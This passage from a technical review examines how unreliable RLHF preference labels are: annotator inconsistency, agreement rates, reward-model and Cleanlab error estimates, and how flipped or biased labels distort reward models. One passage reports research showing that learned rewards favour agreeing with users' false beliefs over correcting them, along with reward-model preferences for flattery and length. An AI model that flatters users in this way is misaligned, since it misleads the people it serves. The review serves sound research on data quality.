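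This mostly doesn't mean that the first choice was arbitrary, because a person can prefer one text and later forget which one it was. The page had also removed the rejected text, which would have jogged her memory. She might prefer A because it is clear, then see B, find it clear enough, and assume she had picked it. The 69 justifications that fitted the original answer are evidence that participants remembered something about their first choice. Some of them may have written from memory without reading the new page properly, but they would still have been remembering reasons for that choice. Showing the original pair again would have been a better test of whether the choice was arbitrary, but Wu leaves the stability of repeated choices to future work.

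The 42 justifications for the swapped answer are more worrying, because annotators praised specific things in an answer they had just rejected. Justifications after an unnoticed swap were about the same length as genuine ones and took about as long to write, so a developer who asks annotators to explain their choices would have trouble telling real reasons from invented ones. But the original choice need not have been random, since people can usually find something good to say about an answer when asked to defend it.

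The 91% is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong in ordinary annotation, where the platform records each choice as the annotator makes it and nobody swaps anything. Wu argues that whether silent participants privately noticed the swap makes no difference to training, because the corrupted label is the same, but that would be true only if something reversed the labels after annotators had chosen. Some older experiments that Wu cites are more relevant. When researchers misled people about which face they had preferred, the false choice influenced their later choices, and when researchers secretly reversed people's answers to political questions, their voting intentions shifted. If a false report can change a preference, the preference is at least partly constructed. Wu did not test whether the same happens with chatbot answers.

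### Changing the choice by changing the task

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change people's choices rather than hold the question constant. Participants learned a simple driving game in which a vehicle loses one point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. They then compared pairs of short paths through the game.

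One sensible way to make this comparison is to add up the points each vehicle collected on its path. The other is to measure how far each vehicle's decisions fell short of the best available moves. The two methods can conflict, for example when one vehicle picks up a coin but drives away from the goal.

The researchers first displayed one of these numbers beside each path, without telling people to use it. One group of 39 saw the points, another of 43 saw the measure of decision quality, and a control group of 42 saw neither. Choices moved towards whichever number was shown. In another experiment, with ten people in each group, the researchers taught participants to apply one of the two rules and changed the question to match. Choices again moved in the intended direction. When trained participants moved to a different game, the points rule carried over but the decision rule did not, perhaps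 because it was too tiring to apply. Rewording the question also shifted choices, but the effect was statistically significant only for some combinations of rule and setting.

All the participants had learned the same scoring system, so the groups had reason to value the same things. In the experiment with the displayed numbers, all three groups also answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?", so the display probably changed what people took "better" to mean. An annotator choosing the more "helpful" answer faces a similar ambiguity, and her training and what she sees on her screen may determine how she interprets the word without changing her values.

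These experiments don't measure how often people contradict themselves, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared separate groups, and no participant judged the same pair under two different rules. Following a rule a researcher has just taught you is also different from being swayed by an irrelevant word. And paths through a game have exact scores, which chatbot answers don't.

### Are these people just not paying attention?

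A simpler explanation for much of this evidence is that paid annotators sometimes click without reading. If so, developers need better quality control rather than a new theory of preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and answer consistently on clear-cut items, but they give no figures for this. They do show that annotators' demographic and psychological traits hardly predict how erratic their harm ratings are, and they find no separate cluster of bad annotators. This is weak evidence against inattention, because conscientious people have lapses too.

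They could have given a better reply using their PluriHarms data. The Goldman Sachs pair happens to work as an attention check, since the right rating is obviously close to zero. Only 5% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points on that pair, compared with 22% on the app pair and 24% on the reactor pair, and largely the same people rated all three. Careless clicks should have been easier to spot on the Goldman Sachs pair, because a random score is usually far from 6. So carelessness that affects all items equally can explain only a small part of the changes on the other two pairs. It also can't explain why the second reactor wording scored 15 points lower on average, since it would have affected both wordings equally. But people may skim more when a request is long and technical.

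An experiment on driving also suggests that context can change attentive people's choices. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare clips of a simulated self-driving car, one faster and one more cautious. Beforehand, some had watched a video of the car driving well and others a video of it crashing. The researchers excluded anyone who failed their attention checks and analysed only answers given with extreme confidence. Among the 46 people left in each group, those who had seen the crash still chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen the good driving. The effect was small, and neither group differed clearly from people who had watched no video. Seeing the car crash is also a fair reason to want it to drive more carefully, so the result doesn't show that people had no preference to begin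 with.

Inattention is hardest to rule out in PRISM. The participant who scored an echo of her own words at 47 and at 1 had probably not read it when she gave it 47. Participants may also have skimmed the responses in the 18 conflicts over small talk, since they had little reason to read closely. Ghafouri and colleagues call all 18 non-attitudes, but a bored participant and one with no preference can give the same slider scores. A developer could fix boredom with better pay or shorter sessions, but most people would have no view on whether "Hi there! How can I help you today?" deserves a 50 or a 100, even if they read it carefully.

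## How many labels do other judges dispute?

Researchers seldom ask the same annotators twice, so they usually estimate how many labels are bad by using another judge, which may be a second person, a set of reward models or a program that looks for labelling errors. Many open datasets lack comparisons with at least two independent human judges, which *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed. For HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Wu used, estimates range from about 4% to 41%, mostly because the checks count different things.

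### Agreement between people

Researchers still often cite agreement rates from two 2022 papers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63% of comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the annotators who produced OpenAI's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that a separate group who had produced none of the data agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

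The 63% comes from only about 320 comparisons. Bai and colleagues suspected these were an unusually poor sample, because their reward model also scored several points lower on them than on the full test set.

An agreement rate is not an error rate. Suppose every comparison has one right answer, and researchers and crowdworkers each find it with probability *p*, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

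$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.63 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.75$$

About 25% of the crowdworkers' labels would then be wrong. The figure would be 37% if the researchers were always right, and zero if nobody made a mistake and the two groups wanted different things from a chatbot.

Two people with identical preferences would agree only 68% of the time if they were as inconsistent as the participants in the three-day repeat test. Agreement rates of 63% or 73% could therefore occur even among people with the same preferences.

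*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, reports that researchers comparing summaries agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement was about 95%, which suggests that most disagreements did not come from settled differences in taste. But some researchers may simply have given way, and the result may not hold for advice or jokes, which are harder to check than a summary that can be compared with the original text.

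### Recent datasets

Agreement in newer datasets depends heavily on whether the researchers measured it before or after cleaning the data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) reports a kappa of 0.27 on the raw data for MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and 0.39 for Nvidia's HelpSteer2, based on the difference between the scores that annotators gave each answer. Nvidia also asked the HelpSteer2 annotators to compare the two answers directly, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025) reports a raw kappa of 0.49 for those comparisons.

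The Nvidia team then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three were far apart. Agreement rose to 0.84. Dropping the pairs whose labels averaged to a tie (22% of the samples) raised it to 0.88. The successor dataset, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, has a kappa of 0.89, also after they removed outlying labels and disputed pairs. This filtering may well produce better training data, but the high kappa is partly a result of the selection. Keeping only the three closest labels would raise agreement even among annotators who answered at random.

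The best recent check on HH-RLHF itself is *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), in which 33 graduate students relabeled 720 pairs. Two students judged each pair, and they could answer "no preference". They gave the same answer for 59% of pairs and chose opposite sides for 19%. In the remaining 22%, only one had a preference. Since 20% of all labels were "no preference", the pairs with matching answers must include about 9% of all pairs where neither student had a preference. If students without a preference had tossed a coin instead, conflicts would have risen from 19% to about 35%. So a good part of the disagreement in forced-choice data may come from people who would have chosen "no preference" if they could.

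The students also rated each answer on its own at a different time. A student's ratings implied the same preference as that student's direct choice 60% of the time, hardly better than the 59% match between two different students. The pairs that caused the sharpest disagreement in each format overlapped by only 25%. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few pairs are ambiguous regardless of format. Any count of the ambiguous pairs in a dataset therefore depends on how the question is asked.

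More expertise doesn't reliably reduce disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers on eight factors using a shared rubric. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where researchers usually consider 0.40 the minimum acceptable. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and interviews suggested that they were applying different clinical approaches. In *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students judged answers against a written criterion for each comparison and reached 0.70, although the team discarded 15% of the samples because the students couldn't agree on them. Writing a specific criterion for each comparison may help, but the psychiatrists' low agreement shows that written guidance isn't always enough.

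### A committee of reward models

Reward models can check an entire dataset, which would be too expensive with people. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) treated eight of the highest-scoring models on a public benchmark as gold reward models, the standard of correctness for their experiment. For each pair in HH-RLHF, they counted how many of the eight scored the crowdworker's chosen answer higher.

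No model supported the label in 7.1% of pairs, and between one and three supported it in another 18.7%. The claim that over 25% of the labels are unreliable comes from adding these two groups. Together they made up 39% of the harmless half of the data and 21% of the helpful half. The share of pairs where no model supported the label was similar in both halves, at 8.0% and 6.8%, so nearly all of the gap comes from pairs on which the models were divided.

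To find out what had gone wrong, Yeh and colleagues had three people relabel 160 pairs, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. They then sorted the problem cases by cause:

| Cause | Committee and annotators reject the label | Both answers are bad | Annotators disagree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| The request is a matter of taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
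| People apply different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| People set different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both answers are harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both answers are wrong or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Some of the mislabelling is obvious. When one user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the crowdworker preferred an answer that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys. But the 64% applies to a small group. The team relabelled 40 pairs whose labels the committee had unanimously rejected, and the percentages in that column fit a total of 33 pairs, of which 21 were plain mistakes. If 21 out of 40 is typical, mistakes that the whole committee catches make up about 4% of HH-RLHF. There will be other mistakes among the pairs where the committee was divided.

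Pairs with two bad answers are a different problem, and were especially common in the harmless half. If both answers explain how to cheat in an exam, an annotator who has to choose the less harmful one may pick arbitrarily. The reward models can't reject both answers either, so their votes may be just as arbitrary. Early versions of the task also confused some crowdworkers, who had to provoke the chatbot into harmful behaviour and then choose its least harmful answer. Bai and colleagues say this often led to errors, which would be measurement artifacts.

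The share of labels without a preference behind them could be well above or below 26%. A coin-toss label is as likely to match the committee's majority as to oppose it, so the committee will dispute at most half of such labels. If coin tosses were the only cause of disputes, they would have to make up at least 52% of the labels. But if the committee were often wrong, the true share of bad labels could be well below 26%. Gold reward models typically learn from datasets such as UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, so the 26% may partly reflect how far crowdworkers differ from GPT-4.

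Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF for *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. On average, the models' scores also contradicted about 25% of the training labels, rating the rejected answer above the chosen one. The team then had GPT-4 judge pairs from a separate validation set. It agreed with only 16% of the 500 labels that the scores contradicted most strongly, compared with 96% of the 500 they supported most strongly. Where the models scored the two answers about the same, GPT-4 agreed with 54% of the labels, which is close to chance. So the most disputed labels probably include many mistakes, but a large share of the other disputed labels are close calls.

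The two estimates of 25% support each other less than they seem to. A model that Yeh and colleagues trained on the original HH-RLHF data matched only 72% of the labels in its test set. A model of this kind will therefore disagree with roughly a quarter of the labels, whether the error is in the labels or in the model.

Other judges also dispute labels made by AI. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, checked newer datasets with one independent reward model. In four of them, including HelpSteer, rated by people, and UltraFeedback, rated by GPT-4, the model's scores matched the labels in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the remaining 20–30% is probably the disagreement to expect from a reward model in any large dataset whose paired answers are reasonably close. There was less disagreement in a dataset about code, where one of the answers more often has a visible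 fault.

### Software that looks for errors

The widest range of estimates comes from Cleanlab, an open-source library. It compares each label with the predictions of a classifier trained on the same dataset and flags labels that the predictions contradict. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, applied it to five datasets:

| Dataset | Who judged | Samples | Flagged |
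|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People, on online forums | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The datasets in the table have different kinds of labels, so the results don't show that HH-RLHF annotators were 27 times as careless as those for PKU-SafeRLHF. Pan and colleagues converted the scores in the top three datasets into simple labels, such as whether an answer's harm was above the median, which a classifier can often predict from the answer alone. HH-RLHF and SHP instead record which of two answers won. HH-RLHF has about 160,000 comparisons, and the table lists about twice as many samples (321,600), which suggests that the team labelled each answer separately as a winner or a loser.

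If so, the classifier had to guess whether an answer had won without seeing its rival. Suppose the quality *q* of each answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two answers in a pair are independent, and the annotator always picks the better one. An answer of quality *q* then wins with probability *q*. A classifier that knew *q* exactly would still guess wrong this often:

$$\int_0^1 \min(q,\,1-q)\,dq = \frac{1}{4}$$

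So a quarter of the labels would look wrong even though all of them were right. That share would be higher when the two answers are similar in quality, as they often are when the same model wrote both. The 39% and 48% may therefore be due more to the absence of the other answer than to mistakes by the annotators.

The low figures don't prove that the labels are valid either, because Cleanlab flags labels that don't fit the pattern of the dataset and so misses systematic errors. If annotators marked every answer that mentioned drugs as severely harmful, the classifier would learn to do the same and Cleanlab would flag none of those labels. This is one reason Cleanlab flagged only 3.6% of HelpSteer labels while an outside reward model disagreed with 20–30%. Another is that Cleanlab checked the scores of single answers, while the reward model checked which of two answers was better.

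### Honest disagreement

All these methods compare a label with somebody else's judgment. Suppose that out of 100 labels, 70 express a preference that most people share, 10 express a sincere minority preference, and 20 are invalid because they were chosen at random. A judge who always knew the majority preference would dispute the 10 minority labels and about 10 of the random ones. The total of about 20 would happen to match the number of invalid labels, but about half of the disputed labels would be valid and about half of the invalid ones would go undisputed.

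Zhang and colleagues tried to find out how much disagreement is sincere by reading the pairs that annotators disagreed on. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators favoured different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer was strongly preferred by at least one annotator.

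These are shares of pairs, and the share of questionable labels could be much lower. If four annotators each independently mislabel 12% of pairs, they will disagree on about 40% of pairs, because all four will be right on only about 60% (0.88⁴ ≈ 0.60).

The researchers identified ten causes, and a pair could have several. The most common was length, which contributed to 38% of the diverging pairs they coded from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, respectively, and requests that could reasonably mean two things contributed to 20% and 22%. For example, when a user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a database server, one answer described the server and the other behaved like one. Errors in the answers, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% and 24%. In MultiPref, 20% of the diverging pairs involved two refusals written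 in different ways, such as a flat apology and a correction of the user's assumption.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, and that treating it as simple noise is wrong. The claim about noise is well supported, since the causes of disagreement are recognisable and recur in both datasets. The claim about individual preferences is less certain, because three of the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and coded only pairs on which annotators disagreed. Most pairs of chatbot answers differ in length, so length could seem to explain a disagreement even if one annotator had picked at random. To show that people hold a stable preference about length, researchers would have to check whether the same person consistently favours short answers.

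Their conclusion can be consistent with the 64% mislabelling that Yeh and colleagues found, because the two teams looked at different cases. Yeh's team found that mislabelling among labels that the entire committee and most of the new annotators rejected. Where the new annotators disagreed with each other, as annotators do by definition in the pairs that Zhang's team studied, plain mislabelling accounted for only 2%.

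Some differences between annotators may come from their employers. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from one vendor mostly called an answer "better", while those from another gave more hedged judgments. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first vendor may have trained its staff to take stronger positions, although the second group also had different and perhaps easier requests. The second group did the multilingual work, so someone comparing the labels might easily mistake the effect of a vendor's training for a cultural difference.

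### Labels that come from a chatbot

A label may also not be the annotator's own judgment. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the recruitment platform Prolific admitted using them to answer open-ended questions. The 34% is self-reported, so the real share may be higher.

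Neither figure covers choosing between two answers. Clicking on A or B takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so annotators have less to gain from outsourcing it. But comparing two long technical answers is hard work, and a chatbot can do it in seconds. Nvidia banned language models for HelpSteer3-Preference but allowed web searches. It also required annotators to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words, which is the kind of writing people tend to outsource to a chatbot.

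Labels that annotators outsourced to chatbots would probably look unusually good in every check described above. In *TaP* (2025), a project that generates preference data, language models agreed with each other on more than 90% of comparisons, while people agreed on nearly 80%. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated 900 chatbot answers. OpenAI's o3 model matched their average ratings better than individual crowdworkers matched the average of the others, with agreement of 0.58 compared with 0.32. If many annotators consulted similar chatbots, they would agree with each other more often and reward models would disagree with fewer of their labels, even though fewer labels recorded the annotators' own preferences. Outsourcing can't explain the disputed labels in HH-RLHF, which came out in April 2022, before ChatGPT.

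### The estimates compared

| Method | Estimate | What it overcounts | What it undercounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers check crowdworkers (HH-RLHF) | 37% of labels disputed | Honest differences and the researchers' own errors | Mistakes that both groups make |
| Two new annotators, ties allowed (HH-RLHF) | 19% opposite choices; 41% if a tie against a preference counts | Different readings of "quality" | Random choices that happen to match |
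| Several annotators per pair (MultiPref, HelpSteer2) | 39% and 24% of pairs diverge | Pairs with a single dissenter | Pairs with only slight preferences |
| Committee of eight reward models (HH-RLHF) | 26% of labels; 39% harmless, 21% helpful | Minority tastes and close calls | At least half of all coin tosses |
| Unanimous committee, confirmed by people (HH-RLHF) | About 4% plain mistakes | Little, but the sample is 40 pairs | Mistakes on which the committee is divided |
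| Ten reward models trained on the same data (HH-RLHF) | About 25% of labels | Close calls and the models' own errors | Systematic errors that the models have learned |
| One outside reward model (four newer datasets) | 20–30% of labels | Close calls and that model's own biases | Errors that it shares with the labels |
| Cleanlab (five datasets) | 1.4–48% of samples | Choices that depend on an answer it can't see | Any error that follows a pattern |
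| Surveys and estimates of chatbot use | 30–40% of crowdworkers, for written text | Use that doesn't affect choices between answers | Use that people don't admit |

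## What do bad labels do to a reward model?

A reward model can tolerate many wrong labels if the errors are random, but far fewer if they all favour the same kind of answer. Much of this follows from the Bradley–Terry model by simple arithmetic. Several teams have also tested it by training reward models on deliberately corrupted labels.

### Random flips shrink the gap

Suppose a share *p* of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, but a random share *e* of all labels are flips, which name the wrong answer. A label then favours A either because the annotator prefers A and the label is right, or because the annotator prefers B and the label is wrong. The share of labels that favour A is

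$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

If the true gap between the two scores is 2, 88% of annotators prefer A. If 20% of the labels are flipped, only 73% favour A (0.6 × 0.88 + 0.2). The gap that fits 73% is about 1, so A still ranks higher, but by half as much. The order stays correct at any flip rate below 50%. At 50% every pair looks like a tie, and above that the model would learn the preferences backwards.

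| True gap | Annotators who prefer A | Fitted gap, 10% flips | Fitted gap, 20% flips | Fitted gap, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.81 |

Random label flips shrink large reward gaps the most. With 20% flips, a small gap keeps about 60% of its size, but a large one is capped because about a fifth of the labels will favour the worse answer however bad it is. Even if every annotator preferred the same answer, the fitted gap could not exceed ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. Random flips therefore make it harder to tell a clearly worse answer from a terrible one by their rewards.

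Flips also make each label less informative. At a true gap of 0.5, a developer needs about 40 labels on a pair for a 95% chance that the majority favours the better answer. With 20% flips, that rises to about 120. The required number grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2*e*)², where *e* is the flip rate, so 30% flips would multiply it by about six. Developers often collect only one label per pair, so the reward model has to average across similar pairs instead. If it sees thousands of comparisons between clear and muddled explanations, it can learn to favour the clear ones even if a fifth of the labels favour the muddled ones.

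### A coin toss is half a flip

An annotator with no preference who tosses a coin gives the wrong label only half the time. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe an annotator who follows the true preference rate with probability θ and otherwise labels at random:

$$p' = \theta p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\theta)$$

This is the flip formula with *e* = (1 − θ)/2. If 30% of labels are non-attitudes, the effect is the same as flipping 15% of labels, and a gap of 2 becomes 1.2. Under the coin-toss explanation, about 54% of choices in the three-day repeat test were random. That rough estimate would be equivalent to flipping 27% of labels and would reduce a gap of 2 to about 0.7.

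Annotators damage a reward model when they choose at random between two responses that other people have a real preference between. Random choices do no harm when nobody has a preference, as with two equally good greetings, because the fitted difference in reward should be zero anyway.

Errors may also depend on how close the two answers are. Liu and colleagues describe a second model, in which a less committed annotator behaves as if every gap were smaller. An annotator at half the full level of commitment treats a gap of 2 as 1 and a gap of 4 as 2. There is no ceiling in this case, because the annotator seldom gets an obvious comparison wrong. Two groups of annotators with the same overall error rate can therefore do different amounts of damage, depending on whether their mistakes fall on close pairs or on all pairs alike.

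### Errors that favour a feature

Now suppose that annotators give extra credit for some feature of an answer, such as its length. If *f* measures the feature and *b* is the extra credit, the chance of preferring A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big((r_A + b f_A) - (r_B + b f_B)\big)$$

The scores that best fit these labels are *r* + *bf*. The reward model cannot separate quality from the bonus, because the labels depend only on their sum. More labels make the estimate of the sum more precise but do not remove the bonus.

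Non-attitudes can also cause this kind of error if people without a preference use a shortcut instead of choosing at random. In the next table, the shorter answer is better or equally good, and 30% of annotators have no preference. They either choose at random or always pick the longer answer. A negative number means the reward model ranks the longer answer first.

| True gap in favour of the shorter answer | Fitted gap if the 30% toss a coin | Fitted gap if the 30% pick the longer answer |
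|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | −0.26 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 0.48 |

The coin tosses never change the order of the two answers, but the shortcut reverses it whenever the true gap is below about 0.9. That includes pairs where 70% of the people with a preference favour the shorter answer. The share of non-attitudes is the same in both columns, so a developer who knew only that share could not tell how much damage to expect.

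Even a small bias in the labels can shift a reward model's scores. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider annotators who work under stress and may come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. If, for illustration, a fifth of labels come from stressed annotators, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer, the overall rate of choosing it on an evenly matched pair rises from 50% to 53%. The gap between the two answers' fitted scores rises from 0 to 0.12. This hardly matters for one pair, but if the same shift recurs across all conversations about distress, validating answers gain a consistent advantage. Nobody has measured whether stress shifts preference labels in this way, and most of the evidence on annotators' working conditions comes from content moderation.

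Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also calculate the effect of correlated errors among annotators who share a vendor, a schedule and similar material. If 1,000 annotators each give one label, in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their labels provide only about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation doesn't change the average shift, but it makes the shift much harder to detect. The margin of error on a 50% rate would be about 14 percentage points, compared with 3 for 1,000 independent labels, so a 3-point shift could easily go unnoticed.

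*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a more general proof for flattery. It analyses requests in which the user holds a false belief, and shows that a statistic of the annotators' bias predicts when the learned reward will favour agreement over correction. The result holds for a family of preference models that includes Bradley–Terry. In the paper's experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common.

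A perfectly fitted reward model would reproduce the bias in its labels exactly, but real ones may exaggerate it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares human preferences for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness with those of four reward models, all trained on the Skywork dataset. Some features that the models strongly favored were only modestly correlated with the training labels, which suggests that the models had amplified a weak pattern. One plausible reason is that length and bullet points are easy to detect and often accompany good answers, so a model can use them as a proxy for quality. However, these comparisons are correlational, and the models' preferences might have come from elsewhere in their training.

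### Does the ranking survive in practice?

Wu, who ran the choice-blindness experiment, also trained reward models on the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. The models were DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with about 2 billion. Wu tested every model on the same 8,552 HH-RLHF pairs, with their original labels.

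Flipping 16.3% of the labels halved the average gap between DeBERTa's scores for the chosen and rejected answers. For Gemma, halving the gap took 32.6%. DeBERTa's accuracy, the share of test pairs where it scored the chosen answer higher, fell much more slowly. It dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20%, 4.5 with 30% and 17.4 with 50%, where it was no better than chance. Wu concludes that bad labels affect reward models without visibly changing the metric developers usually watch.

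"Half the signal" is a fair description, but the real loss is smaller than it suggests, at least while the shrinkage is roughly even. Mathematically, random flips should shrink the gap between scores but preserve their order, so accuracy may have barely changed because the rankings barely got worse. The size of the gap also has no fixed meaning. Halving every score leaves the best answer in first place, and a developer can compensate in training by weakening the penalty for moving away from the original model.

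Wu's other results fit this account. As flips increased, DeBERTa made fewer confident correct predictions, but it didn't make more confident wrong ones. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) had found the same pattern earlier in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. They flipped labels in four datasets, and the predicted probabilities drifted towards 50% instead of reversing. In one dataset, UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels made the probabilities more accurate, cutting the average calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086. The model trained on unaltered labels had apparently been overconfident, so some of the gap that flips remove may not have been justified.

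However, at 10% flips, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of test pairs differently from the model with no added flips. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6.1% of all pairs must have gone from matching the test label to not matching it, and about 5.2% must have gone the other way. The original model had therefore matched the label on only about 54% of the pairs that changed, which suggests that most were close calls. Some would probably also change between two training runs on identical data. At 30% flips, 20.4% of pairs changed and the net loss was larger, with about 12.5% becoming mismatches and 7.9% becoming matches.

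The scores also became more correlated with length as more labels were flipped, up to 30%. The ordinary correlation was 0.16 with no added flips, 0.22 at 10% and 20%, and 0.29 at 30%. This rise suggests that a model relies more on simple features as the labels become less informative. At 50% flips, the ordinary correlation was 0.15, about the same as at the start. Wu also reports 0.39 at 50%, but that is a rank correlation and isn't comparable with the other figures. With 50% flips, the labels contain no information about length, so any preference for long answers must come from the pretrained model or the training process. Random label errors can thus leave a systematic error in the scores, which the Bradley–Terry arithmetic doesn't capture.

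The halving points don't match the arithmetic very well either. With a perfect fit, the gap on any pair should halve at a flip rate of 25% or lower, and at 20% for a gap of 2. DeBERTa's 16.3% is within that range, but Gemma's 32.6% is too high. Gemma's estimate comes from a curve through five flip rates, with three training runs at each, so imprecision may explain part of the excess.

Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more corruption, but Shen and colleagues found no such pattern. With 30% of HH-RLHF labels flipped, a model with 350 million parameters kept 88.6% of its best accuracy, while Llama2-7B kept only 78.9%. A version of Llama2-7B that had already been through RLHF kept 92.7%, but its training had included part of HH-RLHF. Across all datasets and models, the figures ranged from 78.9% to 95.4%. These percentages make the losses look mild because they include accuracy that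 a model could get by guessing. If a model's best accuracy were 70%, guessing would keep 71% of it, so a model that kept 79% would have lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used HelpSteer2, a dataset where annotators marked preferences on a seven-point scale, and replaced some labels with a random point on that scale. It trained Llama-3.1-8B with a loss function designed for graded labels and tested it on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. By the coin-toss conversion, replacing half the labels is equivalent to flipping about 25% of them.

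| Labels replaced at random | Roughly equivalent flips | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.941 | 0.728 | 0.897 | 0.804 |
| 25% | 12.5% | 0.804 | 0.930 | 0.678 | 0.885 | 0.722 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.757 | 0.894 | 0.636 | 0.878 | 0.619 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 0.722 | 0.872 | 0.548 | 0.743 | 0.724 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.532 | 0.542 | 0.441 | 0.480 | 0.668 |

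Afsharrad and colleagues say that performance with a quarter of the labels replaced matches the clean baseline. This holds on a second benchmark, RM-Bench, but the RewardBench average fell by about four points. The reasoning score was higher with 75% of labels replaced than with 50%, and was still 0.668 when every label was random, so differences of several points in a single score may be due to chance.

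The safety score held up best until more than half the labels were random. The researchers think safety preferences have a clearer signal. Alternatively, the language model may already have learned what a harmful request looks like, so a modest number of good labels was enough to teach it which responses to prefer. HelpSteer2 is a general dataset, so this result doesn't show how much errors in labels collected specifically for safety would affect a reward model.

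Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call systematic noise, and the average stayed between 0.808 and 0.846 even when they altered every label. The name is misleading because they moved each label one point up or down with equal probability. This changes how strong a preference looks, but never reverses it or favours any feature. To test systematic error, they would have had to move the labels consistently towards, say, the longer answer. Across all the noisy conditions except fully random labels, the safety score ranged from 0.743 to 0.895.

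### Close pairs and clear pairs

Wu also tested whether it matters which labels are wrong, by reversing the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest gaps or the 30% with the smallest. Reversing the clear pairs left the signal largely intact, while reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed it. For DeBERTa, reversing the clear pairs changed 23% of test rankings and reversing the close pairs changed 40%, compared with 20% when the reversed pairs were chosen at random.

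This is the reverse of what Bradley–Terry predicts. If 52% of people prefer A, reversing the labels turns that into 48% and changes the fitted gap by only 0.16. If 88% prefer A, reversing the labels turns that into 12% and changes the gap by 4. Wu argues that close pairs drive most of the learning, and a correct label on a close pair does cause a larger update. Each update is proportional to one minus the probability that the model assigned to the recorded choice. That quantity is 0.5 for a tie and 0.12 for a correct label at a gap of 2, but a reversed label at the same gap raises it to 0.88 and pushes the model in the wrong direction. Wu identifies the two groups only as the highest- and lowest-margin pairs, so it is hard to tell what produced the result, and other teams should repeat it before developers rely on it.

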